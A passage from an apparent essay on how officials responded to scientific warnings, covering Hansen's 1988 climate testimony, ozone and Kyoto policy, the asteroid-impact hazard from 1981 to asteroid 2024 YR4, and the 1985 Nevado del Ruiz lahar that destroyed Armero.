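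Hansen's famous figure of 99% was his confidence that the warming trend was real. The world was then about 0.4 °C warmer than its average for 1950 to 1980. In his later memoir *1988*, Hansen (2021) explains that annual temperatures typically varied around that average by 0.13 °C, so the warming was about three times the usual fluctuation. He put the probability of so large a warming by chance at about 1%. Connecting the trend with greenhouse gases was a separate step, for which he used other evidence, such as the cooling of the stratosphere while the surface warmed. He told the senators that these signs were only beginning to emerge.

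Reporters simplified Hansen's testimony. A news story reprinted in the Press Herald said he saw only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases, but his figure had been about the existence of the warming, not its cause. He recalls that most stories also said he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. He had told the committee that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect", but he had also described how warming might make droughts in the Midwest and Southeast more likely, and he was testifying during a drought. After the hearing he told reporters, in a line he had prepared, that "it is time to stop waffling so much".

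Many colleagues thought Hansen had gone too far. That same morning, a senior NASA scientist had remarked at a meeting that "no respectable scientist" would claim that human-made warming had already been detected. Jerome Namias, a leading weather forecaster, was furious about what Hansen had said about the drought. Hansen concedes that he should not have speculated about regional winds, which his model represented poorly, but he refused to write a clarification, partly because he feared that admitting even a small flaw would cast doubt on the rest. In June 1989 Richard Kerr reported in *Science*, under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", that other climate scientists welcomed the attention Hansen had drawn but disliked how certain he had sounded.

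They had reason for caution. Hansen's 1% figure was valid only if natural temperature swings over decades were no larger than the record for 1950 to 1980 suggested, and nobody had long enough measurements to be sure. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, judged that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. Later research confirmed Hansen's conclusion, but that doesn't show that the evidence available in 1988 justified his confidence.

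The testimony drew attention. That August, George H. W. Bush, campaigning for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In office, his chief of staff, John Sununu, opposed an international climate agreement. In Hansen's account, Sununu feared that opponents of economic growth would use it to impose their policies. That fear resembles the solution aversion that Campbell and Kay later studied. In May 1989 the White House budget office added a passage to Hansen's next testimony, telling senators to treat his results "not as reliable predictions". Hansen, who thought his text already contained the proper caveats, alerted Senator Al Gore. The hearing then became an argument about censorship, and Hansen couldn't interest reporters in his new findings on floods and storms.

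Oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations also supported the Global Climate Coalition, founded in 1989, which lobbied against binding limits and publicised doubts about the science. Free-market groups objected to the ozone precedent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ozone Depletion's Lessons for Global Warming* called the relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature "poorly understood". Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a paper from the same organisation, accused advocates of manipulating first ozone science and then climate science.

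More than 180 nations signed a Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. The United States insisted on leaving out numerical limits on emissions, then became the first industrialised country to ratify it. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries without also binding developing ones. That December, negotiators in Kyoto agreed on a treaty that set limits only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. The US government had already formally accepted that the danger was real enough to need a treaty, so the main failure was in acting on the warning.

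### Testing the explanations against the dates

Sheldon Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, attributes the difference largely to public understanding. Ozone loss came with simple metaphors familiar from popular culture, and it produced a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk in everyday life. Climate change had neither advantage. A hole in a protective shield is easier to picture than a slow rise in an average, but Americans had abandoned spray cans, and their government had banned most of them, years before the hole was discovered. Europeans saw the same image after 1985, yet in 1987 their governments were still asking for a freeze on CFCs while the Americans wanted cuts of 95%.

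The ozone hole may still have sped up the final negotiations. Sunstein cites research that found its discovery transformed the politics of the talks. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that delegates relied on the global models and did not discuss the unexplained hole. Both accounts can be true if the image of the hole influenced voters and ministers at home while the delegates argued from other evidence.

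The image also didn't necessarily teach people much. Pongiglione (2012), in *The key role of causal explanation in the climate change issue*, argues that people acted on ozone because they understood its causes. Yet Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* reports that the share of Spaniards who thought the ozone hole caused climate change rose from 59% in 2000 to 71.1% in 2013. These surveys came long after the Montreal Protocol and asked about climate, so they don't refute Pongiglione, but they suggest that a memorable picture can spread concern without giving people an accurate idea of the problem. Perhaps people only needed to know that spray cans were harmful to act on ozone.

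Fear of skin cancer fits the early dates better. Scientists had connected ozone loss with cancer before Molina and Rowland published, so Americans heard from the start that they could be harmed personally. But Europeans, again, were relatively indifferent, according to Sunstein, though they could get skin cancer too. The link to a frightening and familiar disease probably made the warning more effective, but it can't have been enough on its own.

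The availability of substitutes explains more of the sequence. Consumers could easily give up CFC sprays because they could buy a pump or a roll-on instead, and the United States banned this use first. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning. Regulatory pressure led American producers to start looking for alternatives, and in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible, DuPont supported an international freeze, though it still denied that CFCs posed an imminent hazard. It may have worried about its reputation, or seen that a worldwide limit would create a market for new chemicals in which it had an advantage over foreign firms. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

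DuPont changed its position more than a year after the discovery of the ozone hole but before scientists had explained it, so the change doesn't look like a simple response to proof. The company also kept resisting deep cuts, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not yet justify them. Later that month, after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The science did eventually influence the company, but by then it also had other products to sell.

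Sunstein explains both responses by saying that the United States acted in its perceived national interest. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, it would have gained an estimated $1,373 billion for the same cost. In the official's arithmetic, C/L was about 0.6% for the treaty and 1.5% for acting alone. An official who took the estimated benefits as the loss if the theory was right should have acted even if he thought the theory was very probably wrong. The estimates depend on applying a low discount rate to distant deaths, but the conclusion would reverse only if the benefits were overstated about 170 times for the treaty, or about 65 times for acting alone.

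Prominent analyses of Kyoto reached the opposite result, finding that the United States would pay a great deal and gain little even if every other country complied. Sunstein claims only that these estimates resembled what American officials believed, not that they were correct. His argument also explains why the United States and Europe switched roles. Britain resisted limits on CFCs, which it exported, and championed limits on greenhouse gases when it was replacing coal with cheaper natural gas anyway. If the cause had been that Americans were more receptive to scientific warnings, or Europeans more cautious by temperament, the two should not have switched within a few years.

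The dates qualify this account but don't overturn it. A study by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle an argument inside the Reagan administration in 1987, nine years after the aerosol ban and four years after the United States began asking for international controls. The main economic study of Kyoto that Sunstein cites appeared in 2000, three years after the Senate vote. Formal calculation therefore can't have caused the earlier decisions. A rough sense that spray cans were dispensable and fossil fuels were not could have, and Sunstein allows for such informal judgements. He also admits that European governments may have misjudged their own interests over ozone. Their position suited Imperial Chemical Industries better than it suited people at risk of skin cancer, so "national interest" sometimes means the interest of whichever group the government listens to.

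Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss. The second point strengthens the case that cost mattered, because a few dozen companies made CFCs while nearly everyone burns fossil fuels. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that the political steps came in a different order. The United States regulated CFCs at home before pressing other countries to follow, but at Kyoto the administration tried to create domestic policy by signing a treaty first, and it lacked the support to carry that through.

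Differences in tone don't match the results nearly as well. DuPont called a technical paper in *Nature* speculative, and European leaders called a worst-case scenario scare-mongering, so restraint did not protect the ozone scientists from being accused of overreaching. Hansen's testimony was mostly numbers and caveats. Opponents who wanted to avoid a costly remedy objected to both styles. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen case histories, including CFCs. Its preface similarly concludes that, when costs and benefits conflict, a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

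### "Erring on the side of least drama"

Scientists who want to sound careful may also say less than they believe. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) propose that scientists are biased towards estimates that are too mild, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". To support this, they collected earlier studies that compared forecasts, mainly the IPCC's, with what happened.

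| Forecast | What scientists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 2001 report | A rise of less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature, 2001 report | A range of possible warming | 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the range |
| Summer Arctic sea ice, models in the 2007 report | Gradual retreat | Faster retreat than in any of the models |
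| Temperature and sea level, 1990 report | A central estimate for each | Both rose less than forecast |

The pattern is uneven. The last row shows forecasts that were too high, and the temperature forecasts in the later reports were about right. The clearest underestimates concern ice and sea level. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had few cases and that some of the studies used overlapping data. A shared error could also have a physical cause, because the climate may respond faster as it warms than a steady extrapolation would suggest.

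Their more direct evidence comes from interviews. Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two of the reports, said both gave too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities. Two recollections can't establish how common this was. But they are evidence that what scientists published differed from what they privately believed, which a forecast that turned out too low doesn't show alone.

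The IPCC's 2007 estimate of sea-level rise came out mild without anyone deciding to play down the danger. Satellites had found parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. The IPCC's authors could have used the flawed models with a warning, tried rougher methods, or presented their total as a probable minimum. Instead, they left out any future acceleration of the ice and gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors still defend the choice as the best available at the time. Even so, an official who took 0.59 metres as the worst case would have been mistaken, and the calm presentation would have made that mistake easier to make.

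Brysse and colleagues trace the bias to the values of science itself. Scientists prize objectivity and self-control, so they distrust dramatic results and demand more evidence for them than for dull ones. Some geologists, for example, resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too sensational, even though they had no industry to placate. Criticism from outside also makes scientists more cautious. In January 1992 NASA scientists measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, and in early February they warned that an ozone hole could form there that spring. Within days President Bush brought forward the American phase-out of CFCs to the end of 1995. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and the *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf. An agency spokesman said it would not issue another press release "until we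 have a complete story to tell". The Arctic did suffer a comparable ozone loss in 2011.

Other climate scientists doubt the hypothesis. A writer at RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, thinks the examples instead show a preference for what scientists can calculate over what they can only describe. The ice sheet example fits this explanation well, because the authors left out the part they could not model. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* quotes Alexis Berg of Harvard, who says climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

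Later comparisons mostly support the critics on temperature and partly on sea level. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007. After adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions, they found that 14 matched the observed warming, which suggests little general bias towards underestimation. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the IPCC's middle projection from the mid-1990s underestimated thirty years of sea-level rise by only about a centimetre. However, it seriously underestimated the loss of ice from the ice sheets, and errors elsewhere offset most of this.

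The evidence for understatement is therefore strongest where the processes are poorly understood and the worst outcomes are largest. Sober framing is supposed to calm the language of a warning without changing the stated severity. If scientists leave out a possibility because they can't yet put a number on it, they change L or its probability in the official's calculation, and readers can't correct for the omission. Scientists can include such possibilities in calm language. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely range for sea-level rise, then added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, because scientists were so unsure how the ice sheets would behave.

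## How the asteroid hazard went from ridicule to policy

People laughed at the astronomers who began warning about asteroids in the 1980s, a reaction that supporters of asteroid defence called the "giggle factor". In *Planetary Defense* (2000), Martin France, an American Air Force officer, described senior people raising their eyebrows when the subject came up at budget hearings, and admitted that even its strongest advocates joked about it. The astronomers met nothing like the lobbying that ozone and climate scientists faced, because no industry profits from asteroids.

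The most detailed account of how the subject became respectable is *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998), by Clark Chapman, an astronomer who took part in much of that history. He favoured a telescope search for dangerous asteroids, but he had received no money to study the hazard and thought many other dangers deserved more urgent attention. He also calls a chapter he wrote "a critical influence", so his judgement of what mattered needs checking against the dates and other accounts.

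### An unfinished report and a "near miss"

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. In July 1981 NASA brought astronomers, geologists, engineers and weapons experts to Snowmass, Colorado, to ask whether asteroids and comets also threatened people. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker chaired the workshop, and Chapman belonged to the group that estimated the risk. They found a small but real chance of an impact that would be far weaker than the one that killed the dinosaurs but could still endanger civilisation.

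The participants wrote a 90-page draft report, but NASA never released it. One of them had worried that proposing nuclear weapons in space, even against asteroids, would unsettle relations with the Soviet Union, and some people later suspected NASA of avoiding the controversy. Chapman interviewed Shoemaker, other participants and the NASA official responsible, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report. Hardly anyone outside the workshop had a chance to hear the warning, so ridicule played no part in this failure.

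Some scientists also wanted to avoid the subject. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper about the present-day danger by Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer. They feared it would distort a rational discussion of the past. After an appeal, they gave the two men space for a poster.

The public heard about the hazard a year later, through an exaggerated NASA press release. Astronomers had found that a small asteroid, 1989 FC, had just passed Earth. NASA called this a "near miss" and said the asteroid would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. But its orbit did not quite cross Earth's, so no change of timing would have caused a collision. Newspapers around the world ran the story. Chapman and Morrison described the Snowmass findings in a popular book the same year, and on 26 June Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members.

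One of them, Terry Dawson, worked for George Brown, a senior member of the House science committee. In September 1990, at Brown's request and after lobbying by a society of aerospace engineers, Dawson added a passage to the committee's text on NASA's funding bill. The committee reasoned much like the official in the cost-loss calculation. It called the chance of a large impact "extremely small" and the consequences "extremely large", and concluded that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat. It told NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them. France attributes the committee's request to concern over 1989 FC and the media attention it drew, while Chapman stresses the book and Morrison's briefing. All of these came within a few months of one another, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered most.

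Support from a prominent politician could make the ridicule worse. Vice President Dan Quayle, whom comedians already mocked, expressed concern about asteroids in a speech to the same society of engineers. Columnists made fun of him, and he reportedly became angry with Pete Worden, the aide who had arranged the speech.

### Spaceguard and the missile-defence laboratories

Morrison chaired the study on detection, which proposed a "Spaceguard Survey", named after a project in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Six telescopes around the world, with 2.5-metre mirrors, would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years they would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Comets arriving from the outer solar system would be much harder to find, so the survey would identify only about three quarters of all the dangerous objects. But if none of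 those was on course to hit Earth, as the committee expected, the estimated danger would fall by three quarters without anyone having to deflect anything.

The workshop on deflection met at Los Alamos National Laboratory in early 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. Edward Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood, who had promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme, were prominent participants. Before the meeting, many of the weapons researchers had received an analysis by Wood and colleagues which wrongly claimed that very small asteroids, which arrive often but burn up in the atmosphere, posed a great danger. Small, frequent objects resemble missiles, and many researchers arrived with plans to use missile-defence technology against them. Chapman and Morrison tried to explain that the serious danger came from asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Teller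 wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the report.

The organisers had kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" and the physicist Robert Park criticised the "star warriors" in the *New York Times*. Some people also suspected astronomers of wanting money for telescopes. These suspicions were reasonable, because the technical error favoured the technology that the people who made it already wanted to build, although an interest in the remedy doesn't make a warning false. Carl Sagan, who had clashed with Teller over nuclear winter, added that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

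NASA gave the asteroid hazard little support. In 1993 it sent Congress brief, diluted reports on the two workshops, printed few copies and issued no press releases. It had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for searches but handed out less than $500,000. Chapman blames this at least partly on the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. But he also reports that Wesley Huntress, the NASA official in charge, thought the subject competed with the basic research he favoured, which would have given him a reason to resist it even without the ridicule.

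The public seems to have objected more to plans for dealing with asteroids than to the warning itself. In a poll reported in early 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that only a quarter of people had heard of the hazard. Respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists told them about it, but wary of plans to act, particularly military ones.

### Turning a rare catastrophe into deaths a year

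Chapman and Morrison tried to make the danger comparable with familiar ones by calculating the average number of deaths it would cause. *Science* declined to send their paper to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994. They multiplied the chance of an impact in a given year by the share of people it would kill. If an asteroid large enough to ruin harvests worldwide hits once every 500,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity, each person's chance of dying this way in any one year is 1/500,000 × 1/4, or one in two million. Over a 75-year life, it is about one in 27,000.

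Their own estimate for an American was one in 20,000. In his statement to a House subcommittee, Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, set it beside other causes of death:

| Cause of death | Lifetime chance, United States |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accident | 1 in 100 |
| Homicide | 1 in 300 |
| Electrocution | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 20,000 |
| Passenger aircraft crash | 1 in 20,000 |
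| Tornado | 1 in 60,000 |
| Botulism from food | 1 in 3 million |

The calculation also showed that most of the risk comes from large impacts. Small impacts are much more common, but they kill far fewer people, and the unharmed parts of the world can send help. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, puts the combined risk from impacts too small to cause a global catastrophe at between a tenth and a hundredth of the risk from larger ones. That is a reason to look for kilometre-wide asteroids before the small objects that had interested the missile-defence researchers.

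Morrison also admits that the average number of deaths a year is "meaningless to most people". Air crashes kill some people nearly every year, while a large impact kills nobody for hundreds of thousands of years and then perhaps more than a billion people. The estimate is also uncertain. Odds of one in 20,000, applied to the whole world, imply roughly 4,000 deaths a year, but Chapman writes of "hundreds" in his history. Most of the uncertainty comes from guesses about crops and how societies would cope.

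A loose estimate of the risk was enough to decide whether to pay for a survey. The search NASA eventually funded cost about $3 million a year. If each American had a one in two million chance of dying from an impact each year, about 145 would die in an average year, so the search cost around $20,000 per expected American death. If the risk were ten times smaller, the figure would be $200,000, still far less than the several million dollars at which American regulators then valued a life. A survey saves lives only if people can deflect or prepare for what it finds, but at these prices it could still be worth funding even if those efforts often failed. The same reasoning didn't justify building weapons in advance, and Chapman opposed doing so.

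### Jupiter, a withdrawn alert and two films

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. People followed the collisions on the new World Wide Web, and amateurs with small telescopes could see dark marks as large as Earth. Before the last fragment hit, Congress had asked NASA for a plan to find dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker, again short of time, took nearly a year to deliver one. Better electronic detectors had made the search much cheaper, and his committee estimated that it would cost about $60 million over 15 years, roughly a fifth as much as the earlier proposal.

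By then public excitement had faded, Republicans controlled the House, and Dawson had left the committee's staff. NASA sent the plan to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against starting it, because money was short. Congress held no hearings, despite the spectacular demonstration and the plan's lower cost.

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit Earth in 2028. The story made headlines worldwide. Astronomers withdrew the warning the next day, and newspapers reported that newly found data had ruled out a collision. Chapman told the House subcommittee that observations published on the internet more than two months earlier were already enough to rule one out, but that the few astronomers doing this work, who were unpaid or paid only part-time, hadn't examined them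 closely. He presented the false alarm as a reason to pay for more people to check orbits.

The subcommittee held its hearing on 21 May, after the alert. *Deep Impact* had opened that month and *Armageddon* was soon to follow, both films about objects on course to hit Earth. Chapman said that *Deep Impact* had probably already earned more than the whole survey would cost. According to France, the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, was also annoyed that NASA had found $50 million for a satellite proposed by Vice President Al Gore, and that President Clinton had vetoed an Air Force mission to an asteroid. At the hearing NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years.

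The alert and the films hastened this decision, but NASA had already put the goal in its strategic plan, without funding it, and had planned a meeting to review its searches before Marsden made his announcement. The Air Force had also begun using LINEAR, an advanced detector on a telescope in New Mexico, which by mid-1998 was making more than half of all discoveries. This let NASA meet much of its promise with equipment the military had paid for. By 2013, NASA had found 95% of the kilometre-wide objects, and none threatened Earth, according to Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013).

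### The Torino Scale and the move to smaller asteroids

After XF11, astronomers wanted a standard way to describe a new asteroid before they knew its orbit well. In 1999, at a meeting in Turin, they adopted a scale devised by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Torino Scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of a collision with its energy. Level 0 means no real hazard, while levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions. Levels 2 to 4 were originally labeled "events meriting concern". In 2005 astronomers changed the label to "meriting attention by astronomers" and added that new observations would most likely bring the object down to level 0. The probabilities and energies that define each level stayed the same, but the label no longer implied that the public should worry and made clear that astronomers were responsible for responding.

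Another withdrawn alert came in November 2000, about a possible impact in 2030. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, noted that this was the second reversal in two years and that astronomers still complained of the giggle factor. It nevertheless called detection "an urgent priority," but dismissed deflection as fantasy.

In 2005 Congress passed a law, named after the late George Brown, that ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but it did not provide enough money. On 15 February 2013 an asteroid less than 20 metres wide exploded near Chelyabinsk in Russia, injuring about 1,500 people and damaging more than 7,000 buildings. Nobody had seen it coming, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. At a House hearing the next month, NASA's administrator said the agency had found only about 10% of the 140-metre objects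 and would miss the deadline by ten years. NASA's spending on the asteroid hazard had already risen from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, and by 2014 it was twice that. The first increase came before Chelyabinsk, which probably contributed to the second.

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a moonlet about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. Dimorphos had taken nearly 12 hours to complete an orbit, and the collision shortened that by about half an hour. Thirty years earlier, Teller's wish to practise on a real asteroid had helped to discredit the subject of asteroid hazards. DART used no explosives, and its target posed no danger to Earth before or after the test.

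### What ended the ridicule

Officials began to act while people were still laughing at the asteroid hazard. NASA adopted its survey goal in 1998, but France and the Los Angeles Times were still writing about the giggle factor two years later. It was not until 2005 that Morrison described it as conventional wisdom that the survey was a "no brainer". NASA's action may have reduced some of the ridicule, because a danger sounds less absurd once it has a budget and a public catalogue.

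Sober numbers can't explain why the asteroid hazard became policy when it did, because the 1994 estimates hardly differed from those made at Snowmass in 1981. The House committee did base its argument on such estimates in 1990, and they helped keep attention on the large asteroids. The collisions on Jupiter made impacts believable, but the plan that followed them went unused for nearly three years.

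A patron in Congress and a modest cost fit the record better, though neither was enough alone. The issue advanced when Brown and Dawson pushed it, stalled when Dawson left, and advanced again when Rohrabacher took it up. But NASA gave Brown's committee very little in 1993, when the proposed survey was expensive, and turned down a much cheaper survey in 1995, when the idea had no strong advocate in the House. Both conditions were present in 1998, when NASA faced an insistent subcommittee and could use military detectors.

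Exaggeration helped as well. The misleading press release of 1989, the XF11 alert and the films all brought attention shortly before or during a push in Congress, though too much happened in early 1998 to tell how much each event contributed. But exaggeration did harm at Los Alamos, where Wood's overstatement of the danger supported a costly and frightening remedy that would have benefited its proponents. In 1989 and 1998, by contrast, the attention went mainly to a cheap search that was not frightening.

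### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, enough to devastate a city, and that it had a very small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review that NASA commissioned, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) together give the sequence of estimates:

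| Date | Estimated chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 28 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

These are NASA's figures. NASA had never recorded a probability higher than its peak figure here for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency (ESA), using its own methods, calculated a peak of 2.8%.

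Agencies had agreed in advance what they would do if the chance of impact reached 1%. The asteroid rose to level 3 on the Torino Scale, a level that merits attention from officials and the public if the encounter is less than ten years away. On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, sent the United Nations its first notice that was not part of an exercise. The space agencies that would plan a deflection mission met on 5 February and decided to wait for more data, since telescopes could follow the asteroid until April or May and the delay would lose them little time.

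NASA made few public statements early on because it feared overdramatising a danger that would probably disappear. It also asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might fall, because such maps leave out the much larger region of space where it would miss. ESA advised its European partners to be open about the facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss. Anyone could still follow the changing probability on the agencies' websites.

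The agencies also explained early that the estimated chance of impact might rise before it fell. In its January statement, ESA (2025) said that this often happens. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every position equally likely. Earth, which is 12,756 km wide, covers about 1.3% of the line. New observations then rule out half the line. If Earth lies in the remaining half, the chance of impact doubles to 2.6%, and if it lies in the other half, the chance drops to zero. These outcomes are about equally likely, so the average is still 1.3%. Most asteroids that reach 1% therefore either drop to zero at once or climb for a while and then drop, and only about one in 78 of those that start at 1.3% goes on to hit. The rise for 2024 YR4 reflected real information, but people should not have expected it to continue.

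Journalists used more dramatic language than the agencies. Space.com ran the headline *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*, and Smithsonian magazine ran *The 'Riskiest Asteroid Ever' Is No Longer a Threat*. But both articles reported that the danger had passed, and Scientific American explained that the estimated probability of impact fluctuated because astronomers had so few observations. Borzych counts more than 75 news reports and says that NASA's posts on X each received hundreds of thousands of views. Those numbers measure attention, not how many readers were frightened or understood the odds.

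Better radar might have prevented the alarm. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer, told Borzych that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact by 2024 YR4 early on. By the time the asteroid reached level 1, it was too far away for the remaining American radar.

The James Webb Space Telescope later measured the asteroid's width at 60 metres, give or take 7, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*. A small chance that it would hit the Moon remained for a year and rose to 4.3%. NASA (2026) then used Webb observations from February 2026 to rule out a Moon impact too. It expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km from the Moon's surface in 2032, and sees no significant risk to Earth in the next century.

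Alerts like this will probably become more common. The Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due to launch no earlier than September 2027, should together find near-Earth objects at about ten times the current rate. Morrison worried in 2005 that people would accuse astronomers of "crying wolf", and field data on false alarms from other hazards offer some evidence on whether he was right. For 2024 YR4, at least, two months of public uncertainty took up little more than telescope time and the attention of a few hundred specialists and officials.

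## Officials with days or weeks to decide: two volcanoes and two epidemics

The astronomers who followed 2024 YR4 had almost eight years before the possible impact, and nobody had to leave home while they collected more data. Officials near a restless volcano, or in the first weeks of an epidemic, have to decide much sooner, and their precautions can disrupt thousands or millions of lives. In 1985 Colombian officials failed to evacuate a town below a volcano in time. In 1991 officials in the Philippines evacuated tens of thousands of people days before an eruption. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an influenza epidemic that never came. In early 2020 the United States and many other countries reacted slowly as a new coronavirus spread.

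### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes. The main danger to Armero, a farming town of about 29,000 people on the plain to the east, was a lahar, a fast mudflow that forms when an eruption melts the ice and the water picks up soil and rock as it rushes down the valleys. Lahars had overrun the site in 1595 and 1845 and killed hundreds of people each time, according to *20th Century Volcanic Eruptions*, a compilation from the US Geological Survey (USGS), but people forgot and built there again.

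Small earthquakes and steam near the crater of Nevado del Ruiz began in November 1984. Colombia had no formal programme for monitoring volcanoes, as West Hawaii Today notes, and scientists had no seismographs in place until mid-1985. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) reports that institutions doubted the danger for a long time, until a steam explosion at the crater on 11 September made the volcano hard to ignore. In October INGEOMINAS, the national geological survey, completed a preliminary hazard map that clearly marked Armero as vulnerable to mudflows.

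The government still didn't evacuate the town. Voight concludes that it acted responsibly on the whole but was "not willing to bear the economic or political costs of early evacuation". It had some reason to be reluctant, because nobody could say whether an eruption would come in days or years, and families who left in October might have had to stay away from their homes and work for months. The government also faced another emergency on 6 November, when guerrillas seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá. About a hundred people died in the siege.

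At about three in the afternoon on 13 November, another steam explosion sent up a column of ash. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991), based partly on interviews in Colombia, reconstructs the next eight hours. The regional director of Civil Defense, in the provincial capital Ibagué, heard about the explosion within about an hour and consulted his counterpart at INGEOMINAS, who recommended preparing to evacuate. At five o'clock the regional emergency committee met, heard a briefing from INGEOMINAS, and used the hazard map to identify the towns at risk, including Armero. By one account, the Red Cross in Ibagué radioed its Armero office at about half past seven and ordered an evacuation.

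The investigators could not confirm all of these alerts, and they found no report of a systematic effort to warn Armero's residents. After ash began to fall, radio announcers and the priest at the six o'clock mass reportedly gave residents the opposite advice, to stay calm and indoors.

The main eruption began just after nine, hidden by cloud and darkness. A storm kept cutting off Armero's electricity. At about 9:45 Civil Defense officials nearer the volcano told officials in Ibagué what had happened. The regional director tried to radio Armero to order an evacuation, but could not get through. The lahar reached the town some time after eleven. Local officials may have had as much as an hour and three quarters to raise the alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. An estimated 22,000 people died in Armero.

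Some messages did get through, but the recipients misunderstood what was coming. Officials told the investigators that some had expected only ash, or a flood like a recent one that had done little damage. The mayor is said to have heard the word "mud" and pictured something slow that would leave plenty of time to act. The flow reportedly swept him away while he was telling someone over his ham radio that he saw little danger. A description of how fast and deep a lahar can be would have been both more frightening and more accurate than what he imagined.

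A false alarm also became much less disruptive during that evening. In October it would have kept residents away from home for months, but after the eruption it would have meant a few hours on a hill in the rain. Officials needed a plan for this shorter evacuation, and they had scheduled a meeting for 15 November to decide how to warn the people of Armero and what to tell them to do. The National Research Council doubts that, without such a plan, residents would have obeyed an order to go out into the storm before anyone had seen the mudflows.

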